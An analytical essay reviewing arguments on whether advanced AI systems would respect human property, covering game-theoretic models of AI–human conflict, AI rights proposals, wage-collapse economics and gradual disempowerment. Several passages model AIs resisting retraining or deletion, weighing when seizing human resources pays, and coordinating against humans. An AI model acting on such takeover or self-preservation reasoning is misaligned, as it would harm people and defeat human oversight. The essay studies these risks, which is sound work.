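### Why almost any agent could use what humans own

Instrumental convergence is a reason to expect that more capable AIs would not respect human property, because systems with very different goals would all have a use for the land, energy and computers that humans own.

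Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, works out how much this lets us predict about an agent whose goals we don't know. He treats the goals as randomly drawn and assumes the agent always picks the option with the best average result by its own standards. By his definition, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of results.

If one door leads to a room with buttons A and B, and another leads to a room with buttons A, B and C, the agent is more likely to choose the second room, because C might do what the agent wants and the agent can ignore it otherwise. Staying alive similarly keeps more options open, since a dead agent can only do nothing, which a living agent can usually do too. If an option widened the agent's choices in every direction, as a large supply of money or energy might, the agent would be certain to prefer it and would accept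 at least a small risk to get it.

But most real choices involve trade-offs, and then we often can't say which option offers more power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets an agent rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any single outcome to 25%, with the other nine sharing the rest equally. An agent that dreads one outcome and likes the others would choose the first option, while an agent that wants only one outcome would choose the second, because a 25% chance is better than one in nine. We can't predict which option an agent will take unless we know something about its goals.

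Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most informative about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which would be tempting whatever their goals. It may be rather uninformative about agents in a world with many powers, where trying to get ahead is risky and means giving up other things they value.

Thorstad complains that people often show only that power would be useful to AI systems and then conclude that the systems would seize it however much that harmed us. He observes that hardly anyone tries to rule the world, partly because most people don't find the idea appealing. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would have an undesirable goal, but we would have no reason to fear it. He says we should expect a catastrophe only if we have reason to think that AI systems would care far too little about humans losing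 control, or would want something else so much that it outweighed the loss.

Thorstad's reply relies on AI systems having some scruples. Hanson hopes that law would restrain even systems with none, so he needs to show that a purely selfish system would do better by obeying the law.

### Why present law might lead to a fight

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that present law gives a selfish AI system no reason to respect human property. The law treats the system as property, so the company that owns it can retrain or delete it at will. If the system's goals overlap with the company's by 40%, the company will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The system therefore has a strong reason to resist, and a reason to fear everyone who would side with the company, which might be most of humanity. Threatening it with punishment won't help, because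 it already expects the worst that people can do to it.

Salib and Goldstein turn this into a game with two players, humans and AIs. Each can attack the other or ignore it. To attack is to try to disempower the other side for good, and for humans that includes shutting AIs down or retraining them. The players receive these payoffs:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore AIs |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
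| **AIs ignore humans** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking back and nothing by ignoring them. If humans don't attack, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and only 3,000 by keeping the peace. The AIs do better by attacking in either case, and so do humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by keeping the peace. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

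Only the ranking of the payoffs matters, not their exact values. If attacking a peaceful opponent brought in only 2,500, neither side would have a reason to break the peace. Salib and Goldstein assume that whoever attacks has the advantage, and they accept that other games might fit the situation. They chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape. They also treat all AIs as a single player, which assumes that the AIs would fight on the same side.

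In this model, a right not to be deleted would not reliably prevent conflict between humans and AIs. It works if humans can keep exploiting AIs while treating them well enough that they would rather obey than fight. AIs must get more than 1,000 from obeying, and humans must get more than 3,000 from exploiting them, since humans could have 3,000 by leaving them alone. A total of 5,000 could satisfy both sides, with 1,500 going to AIs and 3,500 to humans, but no division of 3,999 could. Whatever the right gives to AIs also comes out of what humans would otherwise have, so AIs would have good reason to suspect that humans would one day take the right away.

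### Many small bargains

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, which companies already have. Humans and AIs could then make many small contracts. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use however it liked. They couldn't rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because if either side broke it, there might be no court left to hear the case.

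Contracts matter because even a small sale can be a prisoner's dilemma. Once the buyer has the goods, she does better by keeping her money, and a seller who expects this won't deliver them. A court that makes her pay removes the temptation. In the model, each side then gains 3 from every completed exchange. After 1,667 exchanges each has gained 5,001, more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking, and they can keep trading, which an attack would have made impossible.

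This calculation counts a gain in the distant future as equal to a gain today. Salib and Goldstein say that if agents cared less about later gains, trade would generally just need more exchanges to win. But if agents discount later gains too steeply, no number of exchanges is enough. If each exchange is worth a fraction r less to the agent than the one before, an endless series of them is worth 3/r, which is more than 5,000 only if r is below 0.06%. An AI that trades once a day would still narrowly prefer trade if it valued next year's gains about 20% less than this year's, but an AI that trades once a year would prefer to attack if it valued them even 0.1% less. So the argument works best for AIs that are patient and trade often.

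A patient AI would also have to trust humans. Once AIs have contract rights, the model has two stable outcomes, mutual trade and mutual attack, because each side does best by doing what it expects the other to do. Suppose endless trade is worth 6,000 to an AI that thinks humans will attack with probability q. Its expected payoff is 6,000(1 − q) from trading and 5,000(1 − q) + 1,000q from attacking, so it will trade only if q is below one half. If trade were worth 5,010, it would trade only if q were below about 1%. Salib and Goldstein think granting rights would help build this trust by showing AIs that humans intend to trade.

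They also point to evidence that trade makes human groups more peaceful. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks made Israelis more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the general idea, but they come from people of roughly equal ability, so they are weaker evidence about a party that could do nearly everything for itself.

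Trade can continue only while humans have something to sell, which would mostly be labour once AIs had bought the resources they wanted. An AI that was better than humans at every task might still hire them if a shortage of computer chips limited what it could do, because people can look after machines without using any chips. But if energy were the limit, humans would be consuming what the AI needed most. Salib and Goldstein say it would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve.

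Salib and Goldstein think rights would make a difference only for AIs of moderate power, which might win a war against humanity but couldn't count on it. Humans can control weaker AIs without giving them rights, and no law would restrain an AI that could win without losing anything. But an AI of moderate power could use its property to become that powerful, so Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. They suggest that the law might forbid AIs to improve their own abilities without human oversight or to invest in weapons, with much harsher penalties than the immediate harm would justify. They would also deny AIs some rights that humans have, such as the rights to privacy and to reproduce. Humans might even prepare a way to cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, so that an AI would gain much less by winning a war.

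### The fear of being next

Alaska's total wealth, excluding federal property, is about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it all, and they would easily win a civil war if Alaskans resisted. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi (2026) allows that other Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks the main reason they don't take the wealth is that nobody's property would seem safe afterwards. People would stop working and investing, and each state would wonder whether it was next.

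He expects AI systems to reason in the same way. If a group of them expropriated humans, each member would learn that the strong could now take from the weak, and it might later be among the weak itself. Each would therefore have a reason to leave human property alone even if no human could do useful work. This is the main difference between his argument and Salib and Goldstein's, which fails once AIs have no use for human labour.

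A similar fear seems to affect governments. In 2022 Western countries froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Some European officials opposed confiscating the money outright, even though they could have taken it without a fight and had little sympathy for its owner. They objected partly because other countries might then move their own reserves elsewhere.

Assadi thinks the fear will restrain AI systems only if they own property, because a system that owns nothing has nothing to lose. A paperclip maximiser with a bank account could work, invest and buy paperclips, and it would rebel only if it expected a rebellion to produce more paperclips. Denying AIs rights would also give them a common cause against humans. Assadi points out that slave revolts have often ended in massacres of free people. In 1804, for example, Haiti's new ruler, Jean-Jacques Dessalines, ordered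 the killing of all the French in the country.

Assadi also thinks that giving AIs rights would push companies to solve the alignment problem. If an AI owned what it earned, the company that trained it could recover the cost of training only if the AI chose to repay it. Companies would then want to build AIs that would repay them, and he believes only an aligned AI would do so.

This seems too hopeful to me. An AI might repay the company because it wanted to borrow again, or because training had made it like making payments. We couldn't tell from either motive how it would treat people it owed nothing. Companies might also respond by building systems that did the same work but didn't qualify for rights.

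### When does taking pay?

We can put these considerations into a simple calculation. Suppose that an AI gets a share s of the economy if it trades. If it tries to take everything, it succeeds with probability p and gets nothing if it fails. Taking also shrinks the economy by a fraction d, because fighting destroys things and people stop investing. An AI that wants as many resources as possible will take rather than trade if

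p(1 − d) > s

Suppose s is 0.3 and d is 0.4, so an AI that succeeded in taking human property would own everything in an economy 60% of its former size. If its chance of success is 0.4, it can expect 0.24 from taking, which is less than the 0.3 it would get from trading, so it trades. If its chance is 0.9, it can expect 0.54, so it takes. Taking becomes the better choice once the chance of success exceeds 0.5. The AI's goals are the same throughout, so an AI that had kept the law for years might break it simply because it had become more capable.

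Salib and Goldstein give an example that fits the same formula. If war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning, each could expect an average of 40% from fighting. Both would therefore do better under any peaceful division that gave each more than 40%.

The fear of being next adds another term. Let f be the chance that the AI later loses everything it has taken, because others do to it what it did to humans. Taking then pays only if

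p(1 − d)(1 − f) > s

With p at 0.9 and the other figures unchanged, the AI goes back to trading if f is above about 44%. An AI much stronger than its rivals might not be that afraid.

Giving AIs property could help by raising s. If lawful business brought the AI's share up to 0.7, it would lose by taking the rest even if it were certain to succeed, because it would end up with only 0.6. But d might fall as the AI's share grew. If humans owned 5% of everything and did no work, robbing them might shrink the economy by only 1%. An AI with the other 95% would then take the rest whenever its chance of success was above about 96%. Assadi's argument works only if theft would still cause the thief large losses when the victims are no longer useful.

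The formula leaves out any concern the AI might have for humans, which would make taking their property less attractive. It also assumes that twice as many resources are always twice as good for the AI, as they would be for a paperclip maximiser. An AI that already had nearly all it wanted would be much less willing to gamble.

### Other rules that AIs could agree on

AIs could settle on rules other than respect for human property. Assadi considers three alternatives: one superintelligence could own everything, the AIs best at coordinating could respect only one another's property, or property could belong only to AIs. He thinks humans would be safe only if AIs would lose more than they gained by switching to a rule like these.

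A single dominant AI would have no reason to worry about what anyone else learned from its behaviour. Such an AI might emerge from the runaway self-improvement that Yudkowsky described in 2008, and Assadi puts the chance of something like that at 5–10%. In the model he uses, progress runs away if each doubling of the total research on AI software more than doubles the software's efficiency. He thinks it about 50% likely that recent research has been this productive. But that research had growing supplies of chips and data, while a sudden burst of improvement would have to rely on existing chips and data the AIs generated themselves.

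Perfect coordination would also defeat the argument, because agents that could always reach and keep agreements would not need property rules to reassure them. Assadi doubts that intelligence alone would make this possible. Even fully rational agents can fail to agree, because proving their strength may mean giving away an advantage, and because they can't always bind themselves to keep a promise. Two AIs might design a third, which he calls a treaty bot, to enforce their agreement, but one of them might secretly build in a weakness to exploit later.

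A rule that gave property only to AIs would be most tempting if AIs arrived suddenly, as a separate and very powerful society. Assadi expects a slower arrival, because AIs and humans are good at different things and will have reasons to work together for some time. If many kinds of AI joined companies that humans already owned and worked in, there would be no obvious moment to divide the world into two camps. He compares humans then to a man selling ice cream on a beach, whose cart Amazon doesn't seize even though it is vastly better organised than he is.

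### What past expropriations show

Assadi supports the argument with the example of the Bolsheviks, who between 1918 and 1921 took over Russian industry without compensation, requisitioned peasants' crops and abolished private trade. They expected rapid success, but the economy collapsed and Lenin retreated from the policy within a few years. A civil war was also going on, so it is hard to say how much of the damage the policy caused.

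This example also differs from AIs taking human property, because the Bolsheviks took from people who were doing the work. Henry VIII's closure of England's monasteries between 1536 and 1540 is a closer parallel. He took a large part of the country's land from monks who could not defend it. Other landowners didn't panic about their own estates, and many bought the monks' land from the Crown.

Conquerors have often left much property alone. The British did not confiscate everything in India, where some royal houses kept their lands until 1948, and neither the Mongols nor the Spanish conquistadors took all their subjects owned. Assadi thinks that conquerors tend to take more when the gap in sophistication is greater. His clearest example of conquerors profiting from taking everything is Tasmania. Rising seas had isolated its people for about 12,000 years. They had lost much of their technology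 and had no rulers the British could negotiate with. The colonists killed many of them and exiled the survivors.

AI systems could be as much more capable than humans as the British were than the Tasmanians. Assadi responds that humans and AIs, unlike the British and the Tasmanians, would already share a legal system.

The Cherokees had treaties with the United States government, and many of them had taken up American methods of farming. In the 1830s the government still drove them off their land and sent them to what is now Oklahoma. Assadi argues that this was a mistake that hurt the United States, because other tribes found it harder to believe American promises and the wars against them grew worse. He may be right about these effects, but the expropriation didn't make white Americans doubt that they owned their own farms, because everybody could see which groups were at risk of the same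 treatment.

### Does law depend on human nature?

Grace once thought that law would stop protecting humans when AI systems became far more powerful than us. She partly changed her mind after thinking about what keeps law in place. On her account, the members of a very large group promise to side with the victim whenever some of them try to dominate others, so a strong robber has to face everyone else. This arrangement works as long as those with most of the power keep the promise.

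She finds two reasons for them to keep it that would apply to any kind of agent. One is that plotting is dangerous, because anyone who wants to rob a minority needs a majority on his side, and each person he approaches may report him. The other is that members of the majority may fear being robbed next, since robbing one minority shows that it can be done.

Humans may also obey the law because they are kind or like to do what everyone else does. Most people don't want to rob left-handed people, so we can learn little about what law alone can do from the fact that left-handed people are safe. Grace suggests looking at people whom many others would be happy to rob, such as criminals and hated minorities. She thinks they usually fare much better than they would without law, though she says she hasn't looked into it extensively. Even if she is right, the police and judges who protected these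 people were human and some probably felt sorry for them, and nobody has seen a legal system run entirely without sympathy.

An obvious boundary between humans and AIs would weaken both of the reasons for respecting human property that don't depend on human nature. Each AI could expect the others to side with it without any plotting, and would have little reason to fear being robbed next, because the AIs could limit the robbery to humans. Grace would therefore like to see a wide variety of AIs, including mixtures of human and machine, with trade and friendship between humans and AIs. She warns against giving humans and AIs different laws.

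Her advice is awkward for Salib and Goldstein, who want AIs to have some human rights but not others. Withholding a right to reproduce might stop AIs from outnumbering humans very quickly. But the law would then have to define who counts as an AI, and that definition would make clear to both AIs and humans who was on which side.

### Could AIs keep the law for themselves?

In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs could respect one another's property and still take ours. If you saw a farmer take eggs from a hen in his barn, you wouldn't call him a thief or refuse to do business with him. Humans didn't respect the property of dodos, either. Two AIs could likewise promise not to touch each other's things without agreeing that most of the Earth belonged to humans, who couldn't do much to defend it.

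Assadi, following Grace, replies that we fail to trade with animals largely because we can't talk to them. Ants could clean our pipes if we knew how to ask them, whereas AIs can already talk to us. Being able to talk would help, but it may not be enough. A hen that could talk might bargain for better food, but the farmer would still have the power to decide how much of the farm, if any, she could own.

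Humans also differ from hens in that they already own nearly everything, and AIs would be joining a system of law that humans had built. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this advantage would last. They imagine a city where, by law, mice own most of the property and make the important decisions by running across a board marked with the options, and the human residents must obey. They argue that nobody could say exactly how or when this arrangement would end, but that we can safely predict humans would soon be running the city.

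Unlike the mice in this story, humans can read a contract and notice when someone has broken it. They might be more like a small child who has inherited a fortune. The child can't defend the money, but the law requires adults to look after it for her, and a trustee who steals it may go to prison. However, adults tend to care about children, and all of them were children once. We can't assume that AIs would feel the same about humans.

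Yudkowsky and Soares also think that AIs may be able to examine one another's minds. This would undermine the fear of being next, which depends on not knowing what a robber will do after the first robbery. If an AI could see that its partner would rob humans but never another AI, it would have no reason to be alarmed when the partner robbed humans. Assadi points out that neural networks are hard to understand, even for the networks themselves. But as Yudkowsky and Soares say, AIs could redesign themselves so that others could check whether they were trustworthy, and the gains from mutual trust would give them a strong reason to try.

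AIs might also build a new AI together to represent their joint interests. Humans could ask to take part, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that we could tell an honest design from one that would cheat us. We could ask other AIs to check the design, but we would first need AIs whose values we could trust.

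## Would property be enough to keep humans well off and in control?

Suppose AIs respect human property, for whatever reason. A woman drives a delivery van and owns a small house. Nobody will take her house or break a contract with her. But once an AI can drive the van for less than she charges, she will need an income from other work, from what she owns or from the government.

### An hour of work for 50 cents

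Economists have a well-known reason to expect that she would find other work. In a hypothetical economy with only two services, cooking meals and writing reports, an AI can cook 100 meals or write 100 reports in an hour. The woman can cook two meals or write one report in the same time. The AI is far better at both, but it gives up one report for each meal it cooks, while she gives up only half a report. She therefore has a comparative advantage in cooking, which means that she gives up less other work to cook a meal than the AI does.

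Both can gain from trading. If she spends an hour cooking two meals and swaps them for one and a half reports, she ends up with more than the single report she could have written in that time. The AI gives up one and a half reports for the meals, instead of the two it would give up by cooking them itself.

However, the AI will never give more than two reports for an hour of her work, because it could cook the two meals itself in 72 seconds. If running the AI costs $25 an hour, 72 seconds costs 50 cents. No employer will pay her more than 50 cents for an hour of cooking when a copy of the AI will do the same work for that price. Comparative advantage means there is some wage at which it makes sense to hire her, but as Barnett (2025) points out in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, that wage could be too low to buy enough food.

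She would earn a good wage only if AIs were scarce. If they were scarce enough that firms bid $2,500 for an hour of an AI's time, her hour of cooking would be worth $50. Low pay would matter less if prices fell too. At $25 an hour, the AI cooks a meal for 25 cents, so the 50 cents she earns in an hour would pay for the cooking of two meals, as many as she could cook herself in that time. She would be in trouble if ingredients stayed expensive, which could happen because AIs can't make more of the land that food grows on.

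### What the economists' models assume

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models an economy along these lines. He assumes that computers will be able to do every kind of work given enough computing resources, or compute, and that compute will keep growing without limit. People then earn at most the value of the compute their work saves. He calls work a bottleneck if a growing economy can't do without it, and supplementary otherwise. Energy production is probably a bottleneck, while hospitality is probably supplementary. Computers eventually take on all the bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human, but only because people do it too cheaply to be worth replacing.

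Restrepo explains why AIs wouldn't leave any essential kind of work entirely to humans for long, though people who rely on comparative advantage sometimes hope they will. Compute keeps growing and the supply of human labour doesn't, so the economy would soon need more of that work than humans could do.

He expects wages to be higher on average than before, but labour's share of all income to fall towards zero. If H is the compute needed to replicate all human work and Q is the compute in machines, labour's share is at most

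H / (Q + H)

Suppose ten billion people can each do the equivalent of 10¹⁸ calculations a second, which is at the high end of the estimates Restrepo cites for the human brain. Their combined total, H, is 10²⁸. Today's computers do about 10²¹, so by this measure humans are still far ahead. But Restrepo also cites an estimate that computers could eventually reach 10⁵⁴, and people would then earn at most one part in 10²⁶ of all income.

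Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task humans can. They break work into tiny tasks, rank these by how much compute a machine needs to do them, and assume that technology automates the easier ones first. They also assume that the tasks complement one another, as in a restaurant kitchen. If machines do everything except taste the sauce, the tasters can earn a great deal, since no kitchen can open without one. But if machines take over the other jobs faster than new kitchens open, the former cooks will compete to be tasters, and pay can collapse even though no machine can taste.

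Whether wages fall therefore depends on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. Wages may rise forever if there are always enough harder tasks left for humans, but if machines can eventually do every task, wages collapse however much people save. In simulations where machines take 20 years or five to become able to do every task, output grows roughly ten times as fast as it would on past trends while wages collapse. In another simulation, AI quickly automates a large block of work but many harder tasks remain, and wages collapse but later recover.

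Barnett adds land to the calculation. In his model, output is

Y = A Lᵃ Kᵇ Wᶜ

where A is the level of technology, L is labour (including AIs), K is capital such as factories, and W is land. The exponents add up to 1. Each worker earns what one more worker would add to output. If labour and capital both grow n-fold while land and technology stay the same, the wage is multiplied by n⁻ᶜ. If c is 0.05, a millionfold increase in AIs and factories halves wages. If c is 0.3, it cuts them by more than 98%.

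Better technology could make up for this, and Barnett thinks it may do so for many years. He argues that it can't do so forever, because productivity growth of just 1% a year would multiply output by about 10¹²⁹ in 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below subsistence level within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance that they will within 100 years.

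Restrepo is more optimistic about wages than Barnett, largely because nothing machines need stays scarce in Restrepo's model. Energy, which he counts as part of compute, grows without limit. Korinek and Suh also find that a shortage of an input such as minerals worsens the outlook for wages.

People might choose to keep some jobs for humans. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs", give priests and judges as examples, and find that enough of them could keep wages growing. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, discusses the "relational sector" as something that might stay scarce. Restrepo doubts that the human touch would be worth so much. He asks whether parents would refuse a sick child the best medical care because a machine provided it.

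Even if people prefer human priests and therapists, they need an income to pay for them. Unless AIs also want such services, these jobs can move wealth among humans but can't bring in more from outside. The woman who drove the van might become a yoga teacher, but only if her pupils own some property.

### Richer every year, with a smaller share

In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people much better off even as wages collapse, because people have other income, such as returns on investments. The essay appeared on the website of Mechanize, a company that works on automation and so has an interest in promoting this view. The argument is sound within limits, since someone whose savings grow quickly can live well without a job.

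Suppose that humans own 90% of the world's wealth and AIs own 10%, and that both earn a 20% return each year. The AIs reinvest everything. Humans spend a quarter of their returns on living well, so their wealth grows by 15% a year. Human wealth doubles about every five years, but its ratio to AI wealth halves about every 16 years.

| Years from now | Human wealth compared with today | Human share of all wealth |
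|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 90% |
| 50 | about 1,100 times | 52% |
| 100 | about 1.2 million times | 11% |
| 200 | about 1.4 trillion times | 0.2% |

Nothing on Earth could grow like this for two centuries, but slower growth with the same kind of gap would have the same effect, only later. In this example, humans get richer every year and nobody cheats them. Their comfort depends mainly on how much they have, but their influence depends on their share of total wealth. A pension fund that owns 0.2% of a company will get its dividends, but it won't choose the board.

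A small yearly tax on AI wealth would stop the decline, as it would with the fast-growing group in the earlier example. Once humans and AIs owned equal amounts, moving about 2% of AI wealth to humans each year would keep their shares equal, if humans saved the money.

Wealth is also spread unevenly among humans, which averages don't show. About a quarter of Americans have none. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that inequality among humans would grow without limit unless governments prevented it. In the past, they say, workers benefited when the rich accumulated capital, because extra hammers are of little use without extra workers to swing them. Robots could swing the hammers themselves, so the share of income that goes to owners, historically 20–40% in developed countries, would rise to 100%.

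Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel suggest that with full automation, the income figure could settle at about 0.95 if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same returns. But the rich tend to save more and have access to better investments, so the gap could keep growing, and a family that spent its fortune could never earn it back by working.

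Trammell and Patel propose a progressive tax on capital, and think nearly every country would have to adopt it. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one raises its tax. If she puts all her returns into the other country, she will have twice as much there as in the first after around a decade if returns are 5% a year, or after one year if they are 100%.

### Can humans be priced off the land?

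Even people who are a trillion times richer can't buy a trillion times as much land, so they could own any number of machines and still be unable to afford a field. Suppose that land always makes up 5% of all wealth. In the table above, humans start with enough money to buy all the land 18 times over. After 200 years, everything they own would buy less than 4% of it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls the worst version of this "absolute disempowerment", in which humans struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. AIs could outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials, perhaps because AIs can use these resources more profitably. Barnett likewise imagines AIs buying land to run computers on, bidding up its price until humans can't earn enough to eat.

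Trammell and Patel note that owners of natural resources receive only about 5% of the world's income and that this share shows little sign of rising. They think it may stay low for a long time, but presume it would rise to 100% if solar panels and robot factories filled the world.

Humans also already own the land, so higher land prices make the owners richer. A farmer who owns her fields can keep eating what she grows, however much an AI offers for her land. The former van driver is safe in her house unless a property tax based on its market value forces her to sell. A tenant would be in trouble as soon as the rent went up. Governments could protect everybody fairly cheaply, for example by reserving enough farmland and electricity for human use, but people without land would depend on political decisions rather than their own property.

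### The aristocrats' mistake

The table assumes that humans earn the same return as AIs before spending. In *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, Millidge (2025) doubts this and compares humans to Europe's landowning aristocrats just before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned most of the capital and ran the government, yet within 100 to 200 years they were at best minor players.

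Millidge argues that aristocrats fell behind because the most valuable kind of capital changed from farmland to factories and railways, and newcomers built most of these. An aristocrat could in theory have invested in everything, but most of the growth was in new firms that outsiders couldn't easily identify or buy into. Even today, an index fund holds established companies and misses most start-ups. AIs would probably understand AI businesses much better than human investors do, and could keep some of the gains for themselves. The investors would also have little control over managers who thought faster and knew more than they did.

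Small losses of this kind add up. If the original owners lose 1% of their share to newcomers in each round of growth, they will have half of it left after 69 rounds. If they lose half each round, they will have less than 1% of it left after seven. Millidge thinks today's established owners probably get less than half of the new value in an economy.

One commenter on the essay said that the aristocrats' heirs are still very rich on average, and another replied that only a tiny fraction of the old landowning class still lives on rents. Millidge thinks it is probably better to be a minor rich person with a country house today than a powerful lord several centuries ago. So the aristocrats may be a good example of people who lost their influence but remained comfortable.

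A more serious objection is that the aristocrats' employees and tenants had ambitions of their own. One commenter argues that the aristocrats would have kept their position if a share of industrialists and workers equal to the aristocrats' share of the capital had been devoted to making them richer. AIs aligned with their human owners could likewise find the best new firms and buy them in their owners' names. Property would then keep humans in control largely because the AIs had the right values.

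### When states and firms no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. People have influence through voting and boycotts, but also because they do the work. About 60% of US national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. A company that needs healthy staff and paying customers has reasons to look after people even if its directors don't care about them.

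Suppose a government collects 100 units of tax, 80 of them from ordinary people, and spends 15 on schools and clinics. If closing these would cut what people pay by a quarter, the government would lose 20 units to save 15, so even a selfish ruler would keep them open. Now suppose taxes on AI companies have replaced most of what ordinary people paid, and people pay only 2 units. Closing the schools and clinics would still save 15 units but lose only half a unit.

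A ruler also needs people to enforce orders. During the Soviet coup of August 1991, members of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup soon failed. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI could replace soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse orders, and could help a government stop protests before they start.

Culture could become less dependent on people too. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, manipulative persona called Sydney. People shared its conversations and newspapers wrote about it, so descriptions of Sydney entered the training data of later models, and some models from other companies can easily adopt the persona. Sydney did little harm, but Kulveit and colleagues think it may be an early example of a cultural pattern that spreads partly because machines reproduce it easily.

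These systems may not correct one another. A government could tax AI companies and pay everybody an income, but people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Companies that profited from automation could also spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising to protect it. No AI has to plot against anyone for this to happen, and each one may do exactly what its owner asks. An AI aligned with a company, for example, might lobby very effectively for that company.

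Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, examines a similar breakdown of democratic institutions but treats it as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI, whereas millions of newly unemployed people might vote to stop the process while their votes still counted. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to make stopping difficult, since a country that held back could fall behind its rivals.

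The historical evidence is mixed. Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states, which rely on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one while earning huge sums from it since the 1970s, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in where the state's money comes from. Norway still needs its people to work, teach and serve in the police, though, so its example doesn't show what happens when a state needs its people for almost nothing.

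Trammell and Patel think people could keep power by other means. When machines took over physical work, people who wanted to stay fit went to the gym. They think a society could likewise find deliberate ways to preserve democracy. They also suggest that people may have power because they can destroy things, even if they aren't needed to produce anything. A commenter on their essay replies that biological weapons mostly threaten humans, not a state that runs on machines, and that such a state would have good reason to want fewer dangerous humans.

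### Giving AIs a stake

In the first post of a series called *Classical Liberal AGI*, Patel proposed giving AIs a stake in human institutions. Like Assadi, he wants AIs to benefit from obeying the law, because once AIs outcompete people economically, everything people hope to live on will depend on the law. He would let AIs operate throughout the economy under taxes and rules that aren't too burdensome, honour contracts with them, and respect their well-being.

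Patel compares AIs to working taxpayers and humans to pensioners. By his figures, about 20% of a six-figure American salary goes to old people. Few of these workers would give that much to strangers voluntarily, but they all pay because it is easier than emigrating or becoming an outlaw. They might leave if the tax were 99%. He also thinks humans have a strong bargaining position because they own the factories, power supplies and computers. AIs that rent these from humans should grow faster than AIs that try to build their own civilisation in the desert.

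But workers have reasons to support pensioners that AIs would lack. Most workers have parents, and nearly all expect to grow old, while an AI has no prospect of becoming human. Humans' bargaining position is also temporary, because AIs that have built enough factories of their own no longer need to rent them from humans.

Millidge's advice is almost the opposite of Patel's. He wants to prevent AIs from becoming independent agents that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves, at least until humans can merge with machines. If governments could enforce this, it would stop AI-owned wealth from growing. Kulveit and colleagues also list limits on AI ownership as a possible remedy, but they expect them to be mostly stopgaps, because the more profit a rule prevents, the stronger the incentive to evade it.

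A commenter on Patel's post raises a problem that his proposal doesn't solve. AIs that objected to supporting humans could work within the law, by going to court or using their influence to change it, without having to rebel or emigrate. Britain's aristocrats lost much of their remaining political power legally. The Parliament Act of 1911 ended the House of Lords' power to veto most legislation, and the Lords themselves voted for it.

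## Could an AI civilisation with its own aims be a worthy successor?

If humans lose control of the future, how well it goes will depend heavily on what kind of AI takes over. Some writers think the right kind could do well enough that we shouldn't mind very much.

Christiano raised this possibility in 2018 and called an AI a "good successor" if he would rather hand it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of building an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If a future with aligned AI is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, a future under a good successor must be worth more than 0.9.

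He also guessed, with very little confidence, that unaligned AIs flourishing on their own terms would recover about 25% of the value humans would lose by failing to build aligned ones. He thought further reflection could move the figure to zero or above 90%. The 25% average could mean that every unaligned AI would be worth a quarter as much as an aligned one, in which case none would be a good successor. It could also mean that one in four would be worth as much as an aligned AI and the rest would be worth nothing, in which case it would matter a great deal which one people built.

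### Mattering and being fit to rule

A moral patient is a being whose interests matter morally for its own sake. A dog is a moral patient, but that doesn't make it fit to be in charge of people. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, a commentary on Christiano's essay, separates the question of whether an AI can suffer in ways that deserve our concern from whether its preferences are good. Christiano worries that compassionate people will confuse the two. They may start by arguing that we should care about AIs' welfare and end up believing that we should be happy with whatever AIs choose to do.

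He thinks this happens because people picture AI systems as children who will grow up and make strange art of their own. He says comparing them to corporations would be just as accurate. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe maximising profit, or some distorted goal derived from profit, and it isn't obvious that this would be worth anything.

Companies will also be able to design AIs that seem lovable. Christiano imagines a PepsiCo-like AI that is better than humans at seeming human, so that anyone who doubts it looks like a moral monster. He accepts that people could make the opposite mistake of treating AIs terribly when they deserve sympathy.

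### A planet for a planet

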